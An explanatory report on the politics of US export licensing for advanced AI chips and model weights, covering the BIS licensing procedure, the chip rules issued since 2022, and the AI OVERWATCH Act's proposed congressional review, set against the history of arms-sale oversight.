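# Political pressures on export licensing for advanced AI chips and model weights

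## How a US export licence is decided

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular foreign buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses licences for goods with both civilian and military uses, from commercial aircraft to semiconductors. BIS is a small agency of about 500 people (Timura and Toussaint, 2026, *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*). Most of its decisions attract no public attention, but Congress, the White House, chipmakers and foreign governments have argued over licences for advanced AI chips since October 2022.

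### What the controls cover, and why

An advanced AI chip is a high-performance processor that developers use to train and run AI models, usually by the thousand in data centres. BIS grades these chips mainly by "total processing performance", its measure of computing power. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Three of its products recur in the disputes, listed here from least to most capable: the H20, which Nvidia made to fit earlier limits on sales to China, the H200, and the Blackwell line.

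Factories in Taiwan make many of these chips, but American law still applies to them. BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A regulation called the foreign direct product rule also covers some goods that foreign firms make with American technology or software. In June 2026 BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36 million under this rule for sensors and software that its subsidiaries had produced in Germany and that went to the Chinese company Huawei, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

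The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training, stored as a file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without asking its developer. Some companies publish their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight; others keep the weights private and sell access. The US government has tried once to require export licences for weights, in a rule of January 2025. *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, by the law firm Steptoe, called the rule the first of its kind. BIS never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026.

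The case for controlling chips rests on their military value. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China*, traces the policy to worry about "military-civil fusion", China's practice of turning commercial advances in semiconductors and AI to military use. ECRA commits the United States to restricting exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential. People who favour sales rarely dispute that aim. They argue that selling American chips cuts demand for Chinese ones and so keeps American firms ahead, a view The Standard reported in *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*. Both sides argue from national security, but they disagree over whether a given sale helps China's armed forces more than it holds back China's chip industry.

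### One application, from filing to enforcement

President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), sets out the licensing procedure, and the part of the BIS regulations called *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* matches it almost line for line.

The exporter applies to BIS, describing the item, the parties and the intended use. Once BIS registers the application, the government has 90 calendar days to decide it or send it to the president. In the first nine days, BIS checks that the exporter has classified the item correctly, asks for anything missing and, in simple cases, decides alone. Otherwise it refers the application to other departments.

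The Defense, State and Energy departments may each review any application, though they can tell BIS that they do not need to see certain kinds. Defense concentrates on national security, regional stability and encryption, Energy on nuclear proliferation, and State on a longer list that includes terrorism, crime control and sanctions. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. In December 2025, all three departments received Nvidia's applications to sell the H200 to China, The Standard reported.

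When the departments disagree, the case goes up a ladder of committees:

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial processing | BIS | 9 days |
| Departmental review | Defense, State and Energy make recommendations | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints | 14 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote of assistant secretaries | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
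| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of cabinet secretaries, with Commerce in the chair | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| President | The president | No limit |

The time limits for the stages before a case reaches the president add up to 90 days. Commerce has its greatest advantage at the Operating Committee, where its appointee hears from the other departments, and sometimes from the exporter in person, but can decide without a majority. If a department disagrees, a Senate-confirmed official must make its first appeal in writing, and the head of the department must sign any later one, so most disputes presumably end well before they reach the cabinet.

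*Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, describes the committee as an obscure body that can decide whether deals worth billions of dollars go ahead. The firm's lawyers feared that the committee would be politicised by an amendment, offered while the House was considering the defence bill for fiscal year 2022, that would have let any one agency's view dominate. The amendment would also have made it harder for Commerce to approve a sale over the Pentagon's objection, so whether the committee would be more political with or without it depends on where one expects the pressure to come from.

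The procedure has a weaker legal basis than exporters sometimes suppose. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* and the licensing section after it require licensing decisions to involve the "appropriate" agencies and to come quickly. Congress endorsed Clinton's 1995 order, and expressed its hope for decisions within 30 days, only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no binding force. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore goes too far in saying that ECRA codified the order. A president could replace the ladder with another order. Clinton's order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from the general statutes on public comment and judicial review, so an exporter still waiting on day 91 has no ordinary way to sue.

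A decision can also take longer than 90 days because the clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question, while officials check the buyer abroad, while another government gives assurances about how the goods will be used, and whenever the applicant agrees to a delay. In fiscal 2023 the average application took 38 days. The average for 2025 was 62 days, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), which draws on BIS's annual reports. Part of the slowdown began soon after the Trump administration took office, when licensing officers were instructed to suspend all processing. The pause lasted months, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* in Transport Topics.

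Chip firms seem to have waited far longer than the average. In a CSIS survey of exporters between January and March 2026, 56% of respondents reported an average wait above 180 days, and only 22% were getting decisions within the official limit. Firms with China as a main market reported a median wait of 210 days, against 135 for the rest. Several said that BIS seemed to hold finished China cases at the last step until its leadership settled on a policy. Some had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn where an application stood. The survey has limits, since only 31 firms gave substantive answers, trade associations with an interest in faster licensing distributed it, and the comparison group outside the China market had only seven firms. However, the direction of the results matches BIS's own figures. For the buyer, an undecided application has much the same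 effect as a refusal, and BIS does not have to give reasons for leaving it undecided.

When BIS formally decides to refuse a licence, it must notify the applicant within five days, stating the legal basis, the considerations behind the decision as far as security allows, and any changes that might allow approval. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

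A licence covers only the goods, uses and parties in the application. BIS may add conditions, which the exporter must pass on to the buyer, and the 90-day clock stops while BIS and the applicant agree on those conditions. BIS can revoke a licence without notice, and a licence obtained through a false statement is void from the day of issue.

To enforce the rules after shipment, BIS agents can inspect goods at their destination, demand records, seize shipments and make arrests. Among other things, they look for diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported item to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it. Federal prosecutors alleged large-scale diversion in March 2026, when they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer over about $2.5 billion of American technology, including servers containing Nvidia chips, according to HeadTopics in *Nvidia Reinstates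 Huang as CEO*. Other cases depend on how a company interpreted the rules. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, after its compliance staff wrongly concluded that machines it finished in South Korea no longer counted as American.

### Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

An exporter that needs a licence must apply to BIS, which reviews the application under the policy it has set for that item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows why it should not. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its facts, with no starting presumption. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe a presumption of denial as "effectively barring" exports, although BIS can lawfully approve an application under either policy.

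Much of a review policy's effect comes from whether firms apply at all. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) forecast 100 more applications a year as a result, because firms are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. Refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to how strict the system is. In fiscal 2023 BIS denied 2% of 37,943 applications and approved 85%, according to Maritime Professional. (It presumably returned the remaining 13% or so without a decision, as the regulations allow.) Firms facing a presumption of denial would mostly not have applied, so those figures leave out their lost sales.

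A change of review policy is also easy to overlook. When BIS eased the policy for the H200, the chip stayed on the control list and every sale to China still needed a licence.

### What outsiders can see

ECRA's *Enforcement* section requires BIS to withhold licence applications, licences, decisions and the information behind them, and exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. The only exception is information that the Secretary of Commerce finds it is in the national interest to release.

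Under ECRA, the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction may request confidential information that BIS holds, such as licence applications, so the minority party can see the files too. The committee may publish this information only if its full membership determines that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, relied on ECRA in December 2025 when he and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, to ask why the administration had cleared the H200 for China. The provision on committee access does not itself require BIS to explain a licensing decision.

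In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data on chip licences for Chinese companies. Most of what the public knows about individual chip licences comes from such releases, company filings and leaks to reporters, and the people behind these sources usually favour one side of the dispute.

### The chip rules since 2022

BIS has changed more than its review policy. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the first chip rule a year after BIS issued it. The revision kept the licence requirements for the whole of China, as the National Law Review (2023) noted, and closed a gap that had let designers sell chips just below the limits. Industry and allied governments protested against the worldwide rule that followed in January 2025, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial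 Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that its officials would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the rule that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) removed it.

| Date | Measure | What changed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 October 2022 | First chip rule | Licence requirement for advanced chips, and for some chipmaking uses, in China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
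| October 2023, in force 16 November | Revised chip rule | More chips and more countries; also firms abroad with headquarters in China | National Law Review |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing in three tiers of countries; first control on model weights | Miller & Chevalier |
| 13 May 2025 | Non-enforcement | BIS stops applying the January rule two days before firms must comply | Bureau of Industry and Security |
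| 15 January 2026 | New review policy | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips going to China, on conditions | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | January 2025 rule formally removed; licences for chips in data centres that supply much computing power to Chinese firms, and for five more countries | Morrison Foerster |

BIS can also impose licence requirements outside its published rules by writing to a single company and telling it that a particular product now needs a licence. Nvidia disclosed such a requirement for China in a company filing in 2022.

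### Five points at which politics can enter

Someone who wants to change who gets the chips can try to influence the law, the rules under it, a single application, the terms of an approval, or what happens afterwards. Different people hold the power at each point.

1. The statute. Congress wrote ECRA and can amend it, but it left the president wide discretion and kept no vote on individual chip licences of the kind it has over large arms sales. A House bill, H.R. 6875, would require Congress to approve certain chip licences for China by joint resolution. Failure to legislate matters too. BIS had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, the use of chips over a network by a customer in another country. The bill did not become law, BIS issued the November 2026 rule anyway, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), questions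 whether ECRA supports all of it.

2. The rule. BIS can change its regulations without asking for public comment first; it owes two congressional committees advance notice and an explanation. It does not always do the writing. It announced the November 2026 rule, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Foreign governments can press here as well. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies on its blacklists, and less than two months later, with trade talks with China under way, it suspended the change for a year.

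3. The single licence. Officials can approve, refuse or wait, and a dispute that climbs the whole ladder ends with the president. The president can also start at the top. Donald Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to China, and BIS, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), rewrote its review policy to match five weeks later.

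4. The conditions. Terms attached to an approval can serve aims other than security. Applicants for H200 licences must certify, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips. The administration also wanted a 25% payment on the sales. ECRA forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application, so the government collects the money as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether that avoids the ban.

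5. Enforcement. An administration can leave a rule on the books and ignore it, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress can push the other way with money. It raised BIS's enforcement budget by $44 million for fiscal 2026, and the law firm Mayer Brown, writing for Mondaq (2026), expected at least $10 million to go to policing the end uses of advanced chips. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that it usually refuses. Warren complained through the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July that BIS had added no names since 9 October 2025. In November it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities had been investigating for more than two years over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

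## Congress's power to block individual sales

Congress has no vote on individual chip licences, but it has had one on large arms sales for half a century. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would copy the arms procedure for AI chips. Congress has never stopped a sale through the arms procedure, but it has pushed presidents into changing several, usually by threatening a vote they would find politically damaging to fight.

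### How Congress reviews an arms sale

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 (AECA) covers two kinds of sale. In one, the US government sells weapons to a foreign government. In the other, an American company sells directly, under a State Department licence. In both cases the president must formally notify Congress before completing any sale above a certain value. These are the thresholds that the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) set out:

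| | Most countries | NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice before the sale can go ahead | 30 days | 15 days |
| Major defence equipment | $14 million | $25 million |
| Other defence articles or services | $50 million | $100 million |
| Design and construction (government sales only) | $200 million | $300 million |
| Certain firearms (company sales only) | $1 million | $1 million |

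The notice goes to the Speaker of the House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The notice period is measured in calendar days and continues when Congress is in recess. During that period, Congress can block the sale with a joint resolution of disapproval, which must pass both chambers and then go to the president, like a bill.

In the Senate, a single senator can usually force a vote. If the Foreign Relations Committee has not reported a resolution within ten days, any senator who favours it can move to discharge it from the committee. Debate is limited to one hour on that motion and ten hours on the resolution, so opponents cannot filibuster either. The House has no equivalent procedure. A resolution there gets priority on the floor only after the Foreign Affairs Committee has reported it, so a committee majority that supports the president can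 hold it up by not reporting it.

The president can also skip the waiting period by certifying that an emergency requires an immediate sale for national security and giving Congress a detailed justification. Congress can pass an ordinary law blocking a sale at any time until the weapons reach the buyer. Once the buyer has signed a contract, however, cancelling may damage relations with the buyer's government and leave the United States liable for breach of contract.

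### The hold

Most of the bargaining happens before the formal notice. In February 1976 the Defense Department promised Congress early, classified warning of planned sales, and the executive branch has continued the practice since. The State Department now gives the two foreign affairs committees between 20 and 40 days to review a sale before sending the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. The committees can ask for briefings and raise concerns in private. Tina Kaidanow, then acting assistant secretary of state, told the House in 2017 that keeping these discussions confidential protects relations with the buyer's government.

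The chair or senior minority member of either committee can place a hold on a sale over a serious objection, and the sale usually stops until the department has dealt with the objection. These four people therefore have something close to a veto, and up to two of them normally come from the party that does not hold the White House. No statute creates this power. The State Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the department "generally will not formally notify" a sale under a hold but remains free to do so.

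Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, writes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) that both sides have reasons to respect holds. The executive branch avoids a public quarrel over a friendly government and gives Congress less reason to tighten the law, while the committees get influence without a floor vote every time. The arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee hold, and Congress's only remedy was to try to pass a resolution of disapproval.

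### Reagan and the radar planes, 1981

The AECA originally let Congress block a sale by concurrent resolution, which requires a simple majority in each chamber but not the president's signature. The president could save a contested sale by winning the vote in either chamber.

In his first year as president, Ronald Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia five E-3A AWACS (airborne warning and control system) aircraft, which use a large radar to track other aircraft at long range. The package was worth about $8.5 billion and also included Sidewinder missiles, refuelling aircraft and equipment for F-15 fighters that Saudi Arabia was already buying.

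The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, led the campaign against the sale. Opponents feared that the Saudis could use the radar to watch Israel's air force, or pass what they learned to other Arab states. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, also objected, and some of Reagan's allies used this to present the vote as a choice between Reagan and Begin. Boeing, which built the aircraft, and United Technologies, which owned the engine maker, supported the sale and encouraged their suppliers to contact senators. Mobil, which had large oil interests in Saudi Arabia, also campaigned for closer ties with the kingdom.

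On 14 October 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 against the sale of the aircraft to Saudi Arabia. In the Senate, half the members had signed a resolution of disapproval, and the Foreign Relations Committee voted against the sale by one vote. Reagan met wavering senators, and on 28 October, the day of the vote, he sent the Senate a letter of commitments. Saudi Arabia would share the aircraft's data with the United States, and would need American consent to share it with anyone else or to fly the planes beyond its borders. Before delivery, Reagan would certify that these terms were in place and that there had been progress towards peace in the region with substantial Saudi help. The resolution then failed by 48 to 52, so at least two of the senators who had signed it did not vote for it. In 1985 Congress made the certification a legal requirement.

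In *Interest Groups, the President, and Foreign Policy: How Reagan Snatched Victory from the Jaws of Defeat on AWACS* (1988), the political scientist Mitchell Bard gave Reagan most of the credit for winning the AWACS fight. In *The Water's Edge and Beyond* (1991), Bard counted 782 decisions on American policy in the Middle East between 1945 and 1984. The pro-Israel lobby got what it wanted in 95% of the cases in which the president agreed with it and 27% of those in which he was opposed. These figures do not isolate the effect of the president's position, because lobbyists choose which fights to take on and presidents avoid proposals they expect to lose. Still, 27% is a substantial share, and counting only wins and losses misses cases like AWACS, in which the lobby lost the vote but its Senate allies got conditions on the sale.

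The result is harder to attribute to company lobbying. Boeing and United Technologies lobbied, but so did the president, who offered concessions that only he could make. Senators who changed sides could cite the letter as their reason, whether or not a supplier in their state had also called.

### What the Supreme Court changed

In June 1983 the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha*. The House of Representatives had voted on its own to cancel the government's decision to let a student, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country. The Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that to change people's legal rights or overrule an executive decision, Congress must pass a measure through both chambers and send it to the president to sign or veto.

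The AECA's concurrent resolution had the same defect, since it bypassed the president. In 1986 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The president can therefore save a sale with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

One of the main arguments for Mast's bill is that it applies the oversight process Congress has used for arms since 1976. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group that favours tighter controls on China, makes this argument. The notice and the 30-day wait do date from 1976, but the bill would copy the weaker version of the vote that Congress adopted after *Chadha*.

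The first big test of the new rule came within months. On 8 April 1986 Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the shoulder-fired Stinger missile. The Senate voted 73 to 22 to block the sale, and the House voted 356 to 62. Under the old rule those votes would have blocked it. Reagan vetoed the resolution on 21 May and, in a letter to the Senate majority leader the same day, dropped the Stingers from the sale. On 5 June the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the required two-thirds. The sale of the Sidewinders and Harpoons went ahead.

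Reagan lost the Senate vote by more than three to one but still sold most of what he had proposed, after giving up the weapon that worried Congress most. Without that concession, Congress would probably have overridden his veto. The Senate fell one vote short of doing so, and the House had already passed the resolution with far more than two-thirds.

### The emergency of 2019

In 2019 Donald Trump's first administration bypassed congressional review of 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. By then, many members of Congress wanted to stop bomb sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE because of the war in Yemen. Senator Robert Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, had kept a hold on some of the munitions for about a year. On 24 May Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency and directed his department to complete the formal notification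 of the pending transfers. One was an agreement to make parts of Paveway guided bombs in Saudi Arabia.

The Senate responded on 20 June by passing 22 resolutions of disapproval. The most important of them got 53 votes, well short of the 67 needed to override a veto. The House passed three of them in July, covering the munitions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump vetoed all three on 24 July and the Senate failed to override him five days later, so the sales stood.

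Members of both parties then threatened to remove the emergency power from the law, which Khawam gives as an example of the risk a president takes by ignoring Congress. The power has survived, and Pompeo's successor in the next administration, Antony Blinken, declared emergencies for sales to Ukraine in 2022 and 2024 and twice for sales to Israel in December 2023.

### What threats and holds have achieved

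Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval since the 1970s, by Khawam's count, and none has blocked a sale. Several never reached a vote on the substance. The Senate refused to take up a resolution against munitions support for Saudi Arabia in 2017, and two on drones, munitions and F-35 fighters for the UAE in December 2020.

Congress has had more influence than the list of failures suggests, because presidents have bargained to avoid defeat. AWACS and the Stingers are the clearest cases because Reagan put his concessions in writing. In 2016 members of Congress objected to Pakistan's plan to use American military aid to pay for eight F-16 fighters. A Senate attempt to block the sale failed that March, but Congress still stopped American aid from paying for the aircraft. The State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, Pakistan did not accept the offer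 in time, and the sale lapsed in May.

The Congressional Research Service thinks opposition may have dissuaded presidents from proposing some other sales to Congress. Outsiders cannot count these cases because the early review is confidential, and a sale that an administration drops after a hold looks much the same in public as one it never seriously considered.

### Mast's bill as introduced

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. He and his six original cosponsors were all Republicans, and several cosponsors chaired committees or subcommittees dealing with China or intelligence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which he chairs, quoted him in *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) as wanting Congress to have oversight of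 chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales".

As first written, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require BIS to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a sale of advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. BIS would send a copy of the licence application, including the buyer, the number of chips and the licence conditions, to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, which oversee it. The rule would also cover sales to companies elsewhere whose parent was based in one of those countries. BIS could not avoid the process by issuing a general licence, which allows a whole class of exports without separate applications.

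BIS would also have to certify that it has a verifiable and enforceable way to make sure the buyer does not help the military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking activities of a hostile country. It would have to certify that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers or erode the American lead in total installed computing power. BIS would have to supply the analysis behind each certification.

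Congress could then stop the licence by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days. Otherwise, BIS could issue it. An earlier proposal, the *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025*, would instead forbid any export of advanced AI chips to China unless Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, drafted the bill in August 2025.

The December bill covers data-centre chips that meet any one of several tests. Some tests use BIS's measure of computing power, either alone or combined with performance density, which relates computing power to chip size. Others measure how fast the chip can move data to and from memory or other chips, and these matter mainly for the H20. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill would cover any chip at or above the H20's level. Khawam more cautiously says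 that the H20 probably falls below the computing-power tests but may meet the one for memory speed. The bill sets that limit at 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20 reaches about 4,000, so Bloomberg's reading seems right.

The bill would also have immediately cancelled every existing licence for these chips in the listed countries and required BIS to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy on adversaries' access to chips. The bill set no deadline for that strategy, so the freeze would have continued for as long as the administration didn't deliver one. An administration eager to sell could have ended the freeze quickly by writing the strategy.

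### The version that passed committee

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The main change was a second, stricter tier of chips that BIS could not license for the listed countries. Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) described this as writing existing controls into law, since BIS was already not allowing Nvidia's Blackwell chips to go to China.

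| Chip | December 2025 bill | January 2026 bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | Notice to Congress, on the test for memory speed | Same |
| H200 | Notice to Congress and 30 days to block | Same |
| Blackwell | Notice to Congress and 30 days to block | Banned |
| New data-centre chips above the lower computing-power limits, first marketed after 1 January 2026 | Notice to Congress and 30 days to block | Banned |

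Mast's later text from June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the numbers for the same two tiers. Notice starts at a total processing performance of 4,800, or less for dense chips, and the ban starts at 21,000. For new chips, the ban starts at the lower figure, which would stop Nvidia from designing another product just under the limit, as it did with the H20. Nvidia could still sell the H200, which scores about 15,800 and was already on the market, subject to notice, but a successor with the same computing power would be banned.

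The restriction has no end date, although news reports called it a two-year ban. BIS could not change the thresholds for two years after the administration submits its strategy. After that it could, if a majority of the interagency Operating Committee agreed, BIS consulted Congress 30 days ahead, the administration updated the strategy and the change did not harm national security. Requiring a majority vote would shift power away from the committee's chair, who can decide ordinary licence cases alone. Khawam points out that the two-year period would cover most of what remained of Trump's second term.

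The January bill also dropped Venezuela from the list of countries but let the secretary of state add any other country already under an American arms embargo. It allowed 60 days instead of 30 for notices that arrived during the summer recess. To help sales elsewhere, it let approved American cloud companies put chips in most other countries without licences, as long as they kept ownership and control.

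The Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026) links Democratic support to the amendment containing the ban. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced his own bill in December to prohibit sales of the H200 as well, and he told the committee that he would still have preferred that. The Republican majority rejected an amendment from Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, stating that selling the H200 to China endangers national security. Mast objected that it disregarded the security conditions in the bill. Nearly everyone on the committee wanted Congress to review H200 sales, and the bill received 42 votes, but the parties disagreed over whether to condemn those sales.

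### Sacks, Mast and the influencers

The White House's best-known objector was David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The week before the vote, he shared a post on X with the comment "Correct." The post argued that the bill would make it harder for Trump to position the United States against China, and blamed it on "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff. Mast replied that his bill built on Trump's own decision to keep the most advanced chips from China. He wrote that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell the H200, but "I advise the opposite", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

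Sacks was defending the president's freedom to bargain. If chips are to be traded in negotiations with China, it helps if the president alone can offer or withhold them, and notifying Congress would weaken that control. Mast addressed a slightly different question, whether the H200 should go to China. Some opponents went further and argued that the bill intrudes on the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs. Khawam finds this argument weak, for good reason. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president's authority to control exports comes mainly from statutes that Congress wrote. No court has struck down the AECA's joint resolution procedure in its 40 years.

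The administration was less united than Sacks's post suggested. Mast told the committee that his revised text drew partly on technical help from the administration. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that the power to add countries was one of the changes made with that help. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) described the bill as codifying security requirements from the Commerce Department's own H200 rule.

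In the days before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers, including the activist Laura Loomer, posted strikingly similar attacks on the bill. Two of the posts contained the same typo, a lower-case L in place of the I in "AI". The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns. Two Republicans on the committee, Warren Davidson and Bill Huizenga, alleged that it was a paid campaign, and Mast accused Nvidia by name. Model Republic did not establish whether anyone paid for the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any link.

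Whoever was behind it, the campaign changed few votes in the committee. Only two Republicans, Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, voted no, and neither explained why at the meeting. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted present, said Congress "is not a good regulator" and wanted its review to come at the start of the licensing process so that it would not hold up chip production. The campaign may have had more effect on House leaders. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, who had great influence over whether the bill would get a floor vote, had taken no position on it.

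### Would the chip veto be stronger?

Under the bill, Congress would on paper have somewhat more power over chip exports than over arms sales. The president could not declare an emergency to skip the review, and licences of any value would go to Congress. Officials would also have to sign certifications, and if an official refused, the licence could not be issued, even without a vote in Congress. The certification about military use would be difficult to give for China because its government can require companies to help its security services, and the bill requires an explanation of how the licence conditions deal with this.

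However, the rigor of the certifications depends on the officials who write them. BIS would judge whether its own safeguards were enforceable, and Congress has largely exempted its licensing from judicial review. Commerce decided in January that certificates from exporters, among other conditions, were enough protection for H200 sales, and it could presumably certify the same thing to Congress.

Trump announced the H200 sales himself and would almost certainly veto a resolution against them, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to block them. That is hard to achieve even when opinion in Congress is lopsided, as the Stinger fight showed. A 42-2 vote to create a power to review sales also doesn't show how members would vote on a particular sale that a Republican president wants, because they could support the review power without having to defy him on the sale.

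Another obstacle is that Congress would have only 30 days to enact the resolution, including any veto override. Override votes came 58 days after Reagan's formal notice in 1986 and 66 days after Pompeo's declaration in 2019. In June 2026, Mast's text still set a 60-day wait for BIS's summer notices, but it required the resolution to become law within the first 30 days, which defeats much of the purpose of the longer wait.

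The December bill borrowed the Senate's rules for arms sales, under which one senator can force a vote, and gave resolutions priority in the House. The June text's passage on joint resolutions does neither. It only limits the licensing details that a resolution can mention to the chips and the buyer. Unless another provision supplies similar procedures, party leaders could prevent a vote by doing nothing for a month.

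Congress could also have many licences to track, since BIS expected applications to rise once it eased its policy on the H200. A large arms sale to Saudi Arabia is rare and can hold senators' attention for weeks. A steady flow of licences for different Chinese buyers would be harder to turn into a public fight, and a company could spread its sales over several applications.

The biggest difference from arms sales is the absence of a hold, since the bill would give the committees no notice before the formal one. Khawam thinks that writing holds into law would be a mistake, and perhaps unconstitutional if it made them binding, because they depend on both sides choosing to cooperate. Holds have stopped arms sales, but the formal procedure that the bill would copy never has. A habit of early consultation might develop, but the Trump administration seems to have little reason to start one for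 a bill that Sacks opposed and that would limit a policy the president had announced himself.

Notice to Congress would still have some effect. Under the bill, two committees would see each China licence, including the buyer's name, before BIS issued it, without having to request the file. Members could hold hearings or attach conditions to other legislation. An administration might also hesitate to approve a sale to a buyer with known military links if Congress would see the name. These modest powers resemble the ones that have worked for arms sales.

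### Why a ban works differently

Chips in the banned tier would stay blocked without Congress having to vote on each sale. A president who wants to sell H200s needs only a third of one chamber to uphold a veto. To sell Blackwell chips, the president would have to persuade majorities in both chambers to change the law, and in practice 60 senators, because opponents could filibuster. Congress is usually slow to act, which would make H200 sales easier to complete and the Blackwell ban harder to lift. Enacting the ban would still take the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, but Congress would have to win that fight only once, while the notice procedure could bring a new one with every sale.

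Congress has passed laws of this kind before. Another part of the AECA prohibits arms exports to governments that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, though the president can waive the ban for an essential national security interest. The AI OVERWATCH Act is stricter, since it has no waiver. Congress also moved commercial satellites from Commerce Department to State Department control in the fiscal 1999 defence bill, after concerns about technology reaching China.

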